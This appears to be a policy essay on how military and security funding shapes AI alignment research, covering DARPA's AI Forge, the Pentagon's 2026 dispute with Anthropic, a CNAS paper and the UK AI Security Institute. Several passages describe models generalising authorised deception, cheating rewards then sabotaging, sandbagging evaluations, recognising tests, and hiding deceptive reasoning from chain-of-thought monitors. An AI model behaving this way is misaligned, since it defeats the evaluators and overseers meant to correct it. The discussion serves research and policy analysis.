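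This is closer to Licklider's "Fund people, not projects!" than AI Forge is, because the researchers bring their own questions. Two weeks suits ideas that engineers can test quickly on existing models, but would be of little use to someone working on a theory of idealized agents. One potential applicant also asked who would own the code and what it would take to publish, which the invitation had not made clear.

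AE Studio argued that military funding was good for alignment because the armed forces cannot rely on a system that has hidden goals or behaves unpredictably in new conditions. It hoped the government would pay for alignment research on a scale that philanthropy could not match if the pilots succeeded.

### Whether to take the money

AE Studio's invitation provoked an argument about whether alignment researchers should work for the military. One critic, who was strongly opposed to war, thought armed forces were about the worst possible users of AI because they build dangerous systems on purpose. The critic compared the invitation to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference for help with cleaner drilling. The critic also considered American military action in Iran and Venezuela illegal and saw DARPA as part of it.

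More generally, the critic argued that nobody who took safety seriously could define alignment as making AI systems do what a military wants. In the critic's view, the systems would also need firm moral principles, such as a commitment to peace and lawful behavior.

A defender of the project replied that the Department of War would build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers helped. If they refused, the department would rely on fewer and less capable specialists, and its systems would be less aligned. The defender argued that refusing would let the researchers avoid complicity but bring about the result they feared. The defender added that the pilot was basic research in category 6.1, like the research NSF supports, and did not involve developing weapons. The defender also objected that wanting AI to have good principles was not a technical proposal.

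The last of these replies is weak, because O'Brien and colleagues list five areas of technical research on values, with methods such as training a system to balance several objectives at once. The point about basic research is better, but Widder and colleagues object that the label "basic research" lets researchers avoid asking about military uses.

The main reply is that the department's AI systems would be worse without these researchers. The department will almost certainly keep building such systems, but a researcher's refusal makes them worse only if nobody equally good takes the job and the research would have reached them. Open publication weakens the argument further, because alignment researchers with philanthropic money also publish their methods, and the military can use those without paying for them. A researcher who refuses mainly withholds time that would have gone to problems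 the military chose.

Better alignment may also lead the military to use AI more, an effect the defender's argument leaves out. NSF describes AI Forge as a test of whether this research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Suppose the military uses an AI system on 100 missions a year and it fails dangerously on four of them. Alignment research then cuts the failure rate from 4 percent to 1 percent, and commanders trust the system enough to use it on 500 missions. There are now five failures a year, although each mission is safer. The total could also fall if the AI replaced a method that failed more often or if use grew less.

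The critic's position is also incomplete, because it explains why someone might refuse to make weapons more effective, but many of DARPA's problems matter to civilians too. A method for finding hidden goals in a model could protect hospital patients as well as soldiers. Refusing all defense money means giving up some of that research unless another funder pays for it, and Coefficient reports a greater shortage of people than of money. A researcher therefore gives up little by refusing if a good alternative funder is available, but much more if nobody else will support the idea.

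AI Forge's terms leave little room for researchers who might prefer to take the money but limit how the military uses their work. The permissive open-source license lets anyone use the results for almost any purpose, including in a weapon.

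## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

Unlike the universities in AI Forge, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to limit how the military used its work by writing restrictions into its contracts. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay four AI companies, including Anthropic, up to $200 million each for access to their most advanced models (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). By March 2026 the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a risk to national security.

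### The January 2026 strategy

On January 12, 2026, the Department of War (2026) released an AI strategy, a memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed three days earlier. Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force and described military AI as a race that speed would win. He wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ..."

Hegseth did not estimate either risk. He ordered officials to measure how fast new systems reached the field, how much people used them and how much they helped missions, but he did not order them to measure how well aligned the systems were. He also told the department to remove obstacles in several areas, including testing and certification. A new board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute.

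Other orders dealt with the limits companies place on their models. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to start adding "any lawful use" wording to all contracts for AI services. He also rejected models with ideological "tuning" that interfered with truthful answers. Benchmarks for "model objectivity" would become a main criterion for buying models.

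### Anthropic's two exceptions

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) relies on a later court opinion for its account of what happened next. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

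Amodei (2026) refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved, mostly because he thought the best models were still too unreliable and would endanger American troops and civilians. He added that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defense, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable but the department had not accepted.

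Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was about values. Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allowed every lawful use would allow this surveillance.

Progress in alignment research would weaken the case against autonomous weapons by making models more reliable. But it would make the objection to surveillance more pressing, because a model that did exactly what its operator wanted would be better at surveillance.

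Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the department considered Anthropic's restrictions unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them.

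The remaining dispute was mainly over who should decide. According to the summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department held that it had to judge which uses of its AI tools were safe and that a private company could not. Amodei agreed that companies should stay out of operational decisions, and in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) he described the exceptions as limits on broad areas of use.

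In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer argued that a company is free to criticize the government or decline its business, but that if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a tool that missions depend on, commanders cannot be sure what they can do with it.

### OpenAI's agreement

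OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's deadline and published parts of it on February 28. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes". Its limit on autonomous weapons applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause would not require human control if none of these did. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, and that later changes would not loosen the limits. But the published wording specifies a dated version for only one of them, a Pentagon directive.

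OpenAI relies more on running the system itself. Its models run in the cloud rather than on devices in the field, it controls and updates the safety filters, and its security-cleared engineers work alongside the government. The company thinks these measures make its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's were.

On March 2 OpenAI announced additional wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, a practice Amodei had warned about. The department therefore accepted a limit from OpenAI within days of punishing Anthropic for insisting on a similar one. OpenAI's limit covers only deliberate surveillance, and the company had already agreed to the principle of lawful use. Even so, the episode suggests that the department objected less to the limit than to a supplier refusing its general terms. OpenAI also told the government that it should not label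 Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### The penalties and the lawsuits

On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Formal notice came on March 4. Two days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

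In a memo giving the department's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its power to change Claude's guardrails and weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports connected to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael took the executive's questioning as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

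Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic went to court in both California and Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had continued to pursue work with Anthropic after labeling it a risk.

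The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. That law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails. The majority held that no bad motive is required, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

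Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 law covered only deliberate subversion and deception, because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. The label under the 2018 law therefore still seems to be in force as of early December.

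Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight other companies to use their technology on classified networks. By September, it had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work off Claude, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

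The majority's response to Anthropic's claim that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" may be the most important part of the ruling for alignment research. The judges pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department could not use models "trapped in amber". But every developer does alignment work by training new versions. OpenAI, which can update its filters at any time, has at least as much power as Anthropic to change what its system will do. Although the ruling does not make alignment training a security risk in itself, it gives a company that wants military contracts a reason to avoid training that could look like a limit on lawful use.

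### What "aligned" could mean to a defense customer

Hegseth did not define alignment in the strategy. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points to a definition in the lexicon of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The lexicon defines alignment as a measure of whether AI models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". The definition does not specify which people's values count.

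Under that definition, Hegseth was accepting systems that represent human values imperfectly in exchange for speed. He may have meant only that some systems would make mistakes or fail to follow instructions. Either way, his orders on usage limits suggest he would not consider a model better aligned for refusing a lawful task.

Anthropic takes a different view in the constitution it published for Claude on January 22, ten days after the Pentagon released the strategy. The constitution explains how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why, and it lets Claude refuse seriously unethical requests, even from Anthropic. It may not exactly describe what the military was using, since Anthropic has also built custom models for national security customers. And the dispute was about what Anthropic would allow in a contract, not whether Claude would refuse orders on its own.

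People can therefore mean at least three things when they call a military system aligned: that it does what its operator intends, that it does so only within the law, or that it also refuses some lawful requests on moral grounds. The table shows how systems built to each standard might respond to the same requests.

| Request | Operator intent only | Operator intent within the law | Moral refusal also allowed |
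|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule fuel deliveries | Does it | Does it | Does it |
| Plan a deliberate attack on civilians | Does it | Refuses | Refuses |
| Profile Americans using purchased location data | Does it | Does it, if Amodei is right about the law | May refuse |
| Mislead an enemy about a convoy's route | Does it | Does it | May refuse, if it has learned to avoid all deception |

All three systems would pass a test made up of requests like the first. The second request distinguishes an obedient system from a lawful one. A military has good reason to want the lawful system, since its own personnel must refuse clearly illegal orders, but building one is hard because lawyers disagree about real cases and the model may lack the facts it needs.

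The real disagreement between Anthropic and the department was over the surveillance request. If a company refuses in a contract, the military can look for another supplier before anyone depends on the system. A model that refuses on its own may do so in the middle of an operation, and may be wrong to refuse. That is a strong argument for making refusals predictable, with limits that commanders know in advance, but a weaker one for removing moral limits altogether, because a law can permit something that most people would consider a serious abuse.

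AI Forge's research on following operator intent would improve all three kinds of system, but it would not help anyone choose between them.

### Authorized secrecy, deception and force

The convoy request raises the problem that CNAS considers particularly hard. AI companies usually train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but military and intelligence work often requires the opposite. A system may have to withhold information from a user without clearance, deceive an enemy to protect an operation, or help people use force against some targets and not others.

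The armed forces already expect human intelligence officers to lie to foreign agents and tell their commanders the truth. A model would have to learn that the same behavior is right in one setting and wrong in another, depending on who has authorized it. CNAS worries that such behavior could spread to unauthorized situations.

The CoinRun agent shows how this might happen. Suppose developers reward a model for deceiving the enemy, and in every training example the enemy is someone outside the military. The model could learn the intended rule, to deceive enemies when authorized, or a simpler one, to deceive outsiders. Both rules would earn full reward in training. The difference might appear only when an outsider who isn't an enemy, such as a congressional investigator, asked the model a question.

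CNAS cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat for rewards in one setting became more likely to deceive and sabotage in others. When developers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable, the models did not learn to misbehave more generally. Explicit permission might also keep authorized military deception from spreading to other settings, but CNAS notes that there has been little research on whether military settings make models more or less likely to misbehave.

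It gives other reasons to expect more trouble in war. Fighting produces situations that training didn't cover, and enemies create them on purpose. Some evidence also suggests that training on stories about AI turning on people can influence models, and military AI is a common villain in those stories. CNAS also expects trust to become the main limit on using models as they improve. A misaligned model can become more harmful as it becomes more capable, because it gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

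The paper proposes several kinds of research and testing:

- Realistic test environments that imitate military systems, because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In some 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of this more than 80 percent of the time, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor.
- Exercises in which a red team gets the access a misaligned model would have, such as email or code repositories, and tries to do harm without setting off the safeguards. This is AI control in the narrower sense.
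- Basic alignment research that companies neglect under competitive pressure, with money from the National Science Foundation, DARPA and the intelligence agencies' IARPA.
- Cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets.

CNAS also wants agencies to consider buying sensitive systems from at least two independent developers, so they can use one model to check another. The department's break with Anthropic removed one possible supplier.

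This agenda covers more than enemy attacks, and much of it would help civilian users too. But CNAS defines alignment as pursuing intended objectives and deliberately sets aside whether a system's effects on society are desirable. The research it proposes would help an agency keep a model's deception within authorized limits, but would contribute much less to deciding what anyone should be allowed to authorize. Coefficient Giving, already the field's largest philanthropic donor, funded the paper's case for defense money.

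### An objection from safety engineering

CNAS worries that the military will pay too little attention to alignment. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, have almost the opposite concern. They argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the language of AI safety is weakening standards the military already had.

Those standards go back to the early nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped establish the practice of setting a limit on acceptable risk and judging a technology against it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to everyday risks people accept. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure the risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much is tolerable.

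Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over that decision, using a supposed race with China and speculative threats to human existence to justify moving quickly. These groups have also borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from older fields and given them looser meanings. In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use. If a company calls a few days of trying to trick a chatbot a safety evaluation, a military buyer may wrongly think the chatbot has met that kind of standard.

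Suppose a standard allows one dangerous failure in a million hours of use, and a new alignment method reduces a model's failures from one in 1,000 hours to one in 10,000. A researcher could fairly report a tenfold improvement, and without the standard, a buyer would not see that the system still fails 100 times as often as the standard allows.

Hegseth's phrase "imperfect alignment" is open to this criticism. Under the older approach, he would have had to specify what could go wrong, how likely it was and how much harm the department would accept. But he did not need AI safety researchers to lead him to this position. He justified the trade-off by the need to win a race, not by fear of human extinction, and the race argument seems more damaging than the vocabulary. He also dismissed earlier thinking on responsible AI as "utopian idealism".

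The harder disagreement is over what to do when the older methods do not work. CNAS cites a Patriot missile battery whose timing error in 1991 led to the deaths of 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace such an error through conventional code, but not through the learned numbers in a neural network. CNAS concludes that the government should pay for new methods. Khlaaf and Myers West think a system that cannot meet an established threshold should not be used for the task, and that this would rule out many current AI systems. These positions are compatible if the military pays for the research but waits for results before using the systems, though the strategy's emphasis on speed makes waiting less likely.

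### Steering research through purchasing

A customer can influence research without awarding grants. Suppliers have to develop the safeguards a large buyer requires, and they have less reason to work on those it rejects. A $200 million contract is worth more than 130 of DARPA's AI Forge projects at the first-cycle limit of $1.5 million each. Most of that money pays for access to models, but if a supplier spent 2 percent of it on meeting the buyer's safety requirements, that would be $4 million, more than the cost of two such projects.

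The January strategy already contains rules of this kind. Hegseth wants the department to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Companies therefore have a reason to invest in quick, automated tests, and little reason to develop a test that takes three months. The "any lawful use" clause rewards work on models whose limits the customer can adjust. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September officials described early use of "military-tuned" models.

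Badly designed rules can also make models less safe. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors reading that text can sometimes catch a plan to deceive someone. CNAS warns agencies against simply penalizing models whose reasoning contains such plans. Developers might respond by training a model to stop writing the plans down, which could leave it just as deceptive and much harder to monitor.

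In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would use purchasing to get more information from AI companies. Vincent reports that it would apply to companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and training, and report past evasions of safeguards and actions models took without being asked. Every 90 days, they would have to confirm that the information was still accurate.

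The bill would require companies to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. They would have to report worrying behavior by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem is material. To comply, they would need better ways to monitor agents and investigate what went wrong. This could move money toward interpretability and AI control even if no official chose a research project.

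The seven-day rule gives companies an incentive not to look for bad behavior, because a company that does not look has nothing to report. The Pentagon could reduce that incentive by also requiring companies to search for bad behavior, perhaps with outside evaluators, whom CNAS wants the government to support. The reports would go to the Pentagon, so other researchers would learn from them only if the department or the companies released the details.

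Purchasing rules also fail if buyers do not enforce them, as happened when agencies waived their computer security requirements to get cheaper products. Hegseth's new board can waive requirements that are not in a statute, which is an argument for Congress to write the important ones into law. The Banks–Gillibrand bill was still a proposal in October, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027.

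## The UK AI Security Institute: a security mission with civilian funding

The Pentagon has both a security mission and a defense budget, so studying its programs cannot reveal which of the two redirects research. The UK AI Security Institute also has a security mission, but it is part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. If the institute narrowed alignment research in the same ways as DARPA, the security mission would be a more likely cause than defense funding.

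### The change of name

Britain set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test companies' most advanced models, often before release, and do their own research. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference.

The UK government wanted the AI Security Institute's name to reflect a focus on serious risks, and hoped that public confidence would lead more people to use AI. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of those risks. A new team would study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would also assess risks with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part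 of the Ministry of Defence. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee. He wrote that other parts of the department would continue to work on bias, and that the defense laboratory was helping the institute judge whether models' scientific abilities could also be used for harm. He warned that danger might come from the models themselves and not only from people who misuse them, which kept a central concern of alignment research within the institute's remit.

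Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the announcement mostly formalized an existing focus. Politics may also have influenced it. That week in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had urged governments not to be too risk-averse about AI, and Fortune (2025) found Kyle's message very similar to his.

Whatever the motive, the institute ruled out research on bias even though no defense ministry was paying for its work. Bias researchers could still get money from the institute's department, but they would not have the institute's access to unreleased models.

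### AI Now's criticism

In a statement for the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf (2025) took the partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defense. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate the dangers, such as enemies extracting sensitive data from a model, but worried that superficial checks made in the name of security would clear models for military use before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

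Little of the institute's published research concerns the armed forces' own use of AI, so that part of the criticism has not yet come true. The institute's dependence on industry is a stronger reason for concern. On the day of the name change, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute evaluates, on using AI in public services. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective but note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. An evaluator that could lose access to models after a harsh report has a reason to soften its findings, regardless of who funds it.

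### The research agenda

The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* on May 6, 2025, according to the trade association techUK (2025). The agenda covers six areas of risk: cyberattacks, science that could also help make weapons, crime, autonomous systems, AI's influence on people, and the resilience of society. Some of this goes well beyond the usual meaning of "security". For instance, the institute planned to study emotional bonds with chatbots and the economic effects of changes in the job market.

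The institute withheld details of its work on dangerous science and said its work was too sensitive to describe in full. A civilian ministry can therefore keep research secret too. But the institute also publishes a good deal, including software for testing methods of AI control and its researchers' study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people.

One group studies whether models could escape human control. It is particularly concerned about sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities or bad behavior from evaluators. A model might misbehave so rarely that a test would probably miss it. Suppose it does so once in 10,000 uses, at random. The chance that evaluators see nothing wrong in 1,000 trials is

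(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

They would miss the problem about 90 percent of the time, yet in a million uses the model would misbehave about 100 times.

The institute's alignment team started with honesty, because a dishonest system could hide other dangers and sabotage the research people use it for. The team looks for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a system will have some property if its training has converged, or settled on a stable solution. Researchers need separate evidence that the training has converged.

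This is difficult in debate, for example, because a dishonest system can quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent impractically long to find. If every extra step in the argument doubled the work of refuting it, 30 extra steps would multiply that work by about a billion. The team wants debate rules that prevent this, and experiments to check whether such arguments appear in practice.

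The institute also wants to keep training models while people use them, so that they don't become dishonest in new situations. In CoinRun, further training after the coin had moved would have stopped rewarding the agent for simply reaching the wall. DARPA's challenge on continual learning involves a similar technique, but mainly to help systems keep up with changing threats. The institute points out that this training works only on average, and that one dishonest answer could cause harm when the stakes are high.

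Delaney and colleagues found that companies had published little research involving formal proofs. But the institute's interest in debate may be due more to its staff than to its mission or funding, since Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, was its chief scientist at the time.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund of £15 million, or about $20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts spending on technical alignment and oversight by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) at around $12 million for the previous year. The funder's much larger total for that year also covers security and fieldbuilding.

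By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, or about $36 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the fund's backers, which include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropies, investors and four technology companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic). No defense ministry is among them. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

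The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their proposals. Sixty projects in eight countries received grants averaging about £450,000.

The institute invited theory as readily as experiments. In the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, the questions for each discipline run roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The winning projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. Three of them give an idea of the range:

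- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. Many different solutions can earn a high score in training, as in CoinRun, and it is hard to predict which one a model will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli hope to steer training toward aligned solutions even when a misaligned one is simpler.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. One of their subjects is memory, since developers can make an AI system forget things on purpose. A system that could not remember earlier tests, for example, might find it harder to recognize the next one.
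- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

The institute picked these examples to show variety, so the other 57 grants may be more conventional. Even so, its security mission did not stop it from funding economics and abstract theory.

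The rules on publication are less clear. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, the institute replied that any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of its money. Investors might have concerns about commercial or sensitive information, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Grantees own what they invent, but the project gets a free license to use it. The defense-funded AI Forge makes a firmer written promise of openness, because all its work must qualify as fundamental research. The British terms may be just as open in practice, but a researcher would have to ask the institute to find out.

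The government had said a second round would open in summer 2026. By August, the AI Security Institute had written on its *The Alignment Project* webpage that a similar program was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the funding to growing concern about cyber risks, after OpenAI and Anthropic models caused security incidents during testing. The institute could therefore grow quickly while alignment grants become a smaller part of its work.

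### Comparison with AI Forge

| | AI Forge | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | DARPA, with the National Science Foundation and other US agencies as sponsors | Britain's science ministry, other public bodies, companies, philanthropies and investors |
| Length of grants | 12 months | Usually 6 to 24 months, but 4 to 6 if the institute pays directly |
| Who may apply | US universities and military academies, with one abstract each; a US citizen or permanent resident must lead | Universities, nonprofits and some companies in any country, with no limit per institution |
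| What counts as success | A demonstration to the governing council of results that help make AI reliable for national security | A final report, with papers, code or experiments that help prevent harm from misaligned AI |
| What is missing | Conflicts between operators and the people their systems affect | A question about whose values should prevail when people disagree |

Short grants are not unique to defense agencies, since the ones the institute pays for directly are the shortest of all. The institute gave no reason, but it may be that the British government's financial year ends in March, about four months after the institute planned to announce awards in November 2025. Four months is too short for most theoretical work, so a theorist would do better with funding from one of the project's other backers.

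The British fund and DARPA's AI Forge differ most in who may apply. The British fund accepted researchers of any nationality, subject to financial and legal checks, and let a university submit any number of distinct proposals. A funder with a security mission therefore does not have to restrict who leads the research. GovSignals notes that AI Forge also excludes US national laboratories, so DARPA's rules do not only exclude foreigners.

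Both programs expect practical results. Applicants to the Alignment Project had to meet an "actionability" criterion, meaning that their results should be tangible and relevant to real needs. The programs differ in whose needs come first. DARPA often describes failure as a departure from what the operator wants. The Alignment Project asks how to stop AI systems from endangering "our collective security", and how to design systems that do not try to endanger it. A system that faithfully carried out a dangerous order could still be a failure by that standard.

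Neither program focuses on disagreement about values. But the Alignment Project accepts non-technical proposals and has a psychologist among its advisers, so a researcher studying such disagreement could make a case for a grant there.

### Other explanations for the differences

The British grants show that a security mission does not always push out theory or economics. The British and DARPA programs differ in many ways besides their funding, so comparing them cannot establish that DARPA's agenda is narrower because of its defense funding.

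The two programs differ in size and staff. A funder making 60 grants can afford a few unusual projects, whereas DARPA expected to fund only several projects a year. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some from leading AI companies, and its alignment researchers helped applicants develop their proposals. DARPA drew up its challenges with companies and government agencies. Irving now leads the research organization Resolution, so the institute's priorities may change even if its mission and ministry stay the same.

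Security and defense are also not fully separate in either country. The British institute works with a military laboratory, and the civilian National Science Foundation helps lead AI Forge. Some of DARPA's restrictions on foreign researchers could stem from American politics and might have applied whichever agency was paying.

Comparisons within each country would avoid some of these problems. In the United States, researchers could compare AI Forge's awards with alignment grants that the National Science Foundation makes alone. In Britain, they could sort the 60 Alignment Project grants by funder, then check whether the ministry, the companies and the philanthropies chose different subjects or set different publication terms.

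## What the cases share, where they differ and how large the effects are

Nobody appears to have made such comparisons within alignment research yet, so the older sciences are still the best guide to what defense funding changes. The table compares six historical cases with two recent DARPA programs.

| Case | Patron's share of the money | Other patrons | Time allowed | Who defined success | Openness | Lasting effect |
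|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University physics, 1949–54 | 96–98% of basic research | NSF, still small | Years | Mostly physicists | Mostly open; weapons work secret | A much larger field, with more work on devices |
| Oceanography after 1945 | Most deep-sea research | Few | Decades | The Navy set many of the problems | Much sea-floor data secret | Strong on deep currents, weak on marine life |
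| AI under Licklider, 1960s | Most | Few | Long grants | The researchers | Mostly open | Lasting laboratories, no agreed methods |
| Speech recognition, from 1987 | Not known | Companies such as IBM | A year between tests | DARPA, by an agreed error rate | Open; teams explained their methods | Benchmarks throughout AI |
| Computer security, 1970s–80s | Much of the work on formal proof | Few | Many years | The military, then the NSA's rating center | Models public; some tools under export control | Formal models centered on secrecy |
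| University cryptography, 1975–82 | The NSA offered money, but NSF paid | NSF | Ordinary grants | The researchers | Open, with voluntary review | An independent public field |
| Explainable AI, 2017–21 | Large for its topic | Companies, philanthropies | Four years | DARPA, partly through user studies | Open | Unclear; later growth had other funders |
| AI Forge, 2026 | Small | Companies, philanthropies, other governments | 12 months | A council led by DARPA | Open by rule | Too early to judge |

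### What went with a narrow agenda

Research agendas sometimes stayed broad even when one patron supplied nearly all the money. Defense agencies paid for almost all basic physics at American universities, yet particle physics flourished. ARPA had few rivals as a funder in the 1960s, yet Licklider's grantees could study almost anything. In both cases the researchers largely decided what counted as good work, and the patron was willing to wait for results.

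Research agendas narrowed when the funder also defined success. The Orange Book made secrecy the main property to prove, and the speech contests made a low error rate the main reason to fund a method. The Navy's influence on oceanography was looser, but questions outside its mission, such as how noise affects whales, went unanswered for decades.

Patient funders usually also gave researchers freedom, so it is hard to tell which of the two kept an agenda broad. Two cases help separate them. Researchers on program verification had military support for more than a decade, yet much of the early American work still concerned secrecy. Britain's Alignment Project offered some grants of only four to six months, but the fund as a whole supported work in economics and abstract theory. Though there are only two, these cases suggest that a funder's definition of success matters more than the length of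 its grants.

Grant length probably affects how researchers work. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered a nationally representative sample of academics a hypothetical grant with randomly chosen terms. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to take risks. Both longer and larger grants made researchers care less about speed. People do not always act as they predict in a survey, but if these academics did, a 12-month limit like AI Forge's would make tenured professors more cautious and applicants in general more hurried.

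Access to other funders mattered most for openness. Rivest and Adleman could turn to the NSF when the NSA wanted to fund their work itself. Oceanographers had few other funders, and much of their best data stayed secret.

### Why the famous cases may mislead

Historians chose these cases partly because the effects were striking. Few people write books about military programs that left a science mostly unchanged.

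Histories of military-funded sciences can explain how redirection happens, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens or how large it usually is. Suppose the military funds 100 sciences and strongly redirects 20 of them. If historians study 10 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80, someone who reads all 14 studies will find strong redirection in 10 of them, or 71 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent.

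Secrecy biases the histories in the other direction, because they also omit research that stayed entirely classified, where a patron's influence may have been greatest.

Economists have avoided some of these problems by studying large numbers of scientists, companies or patents, including the ones to which nothing remarkable happened.

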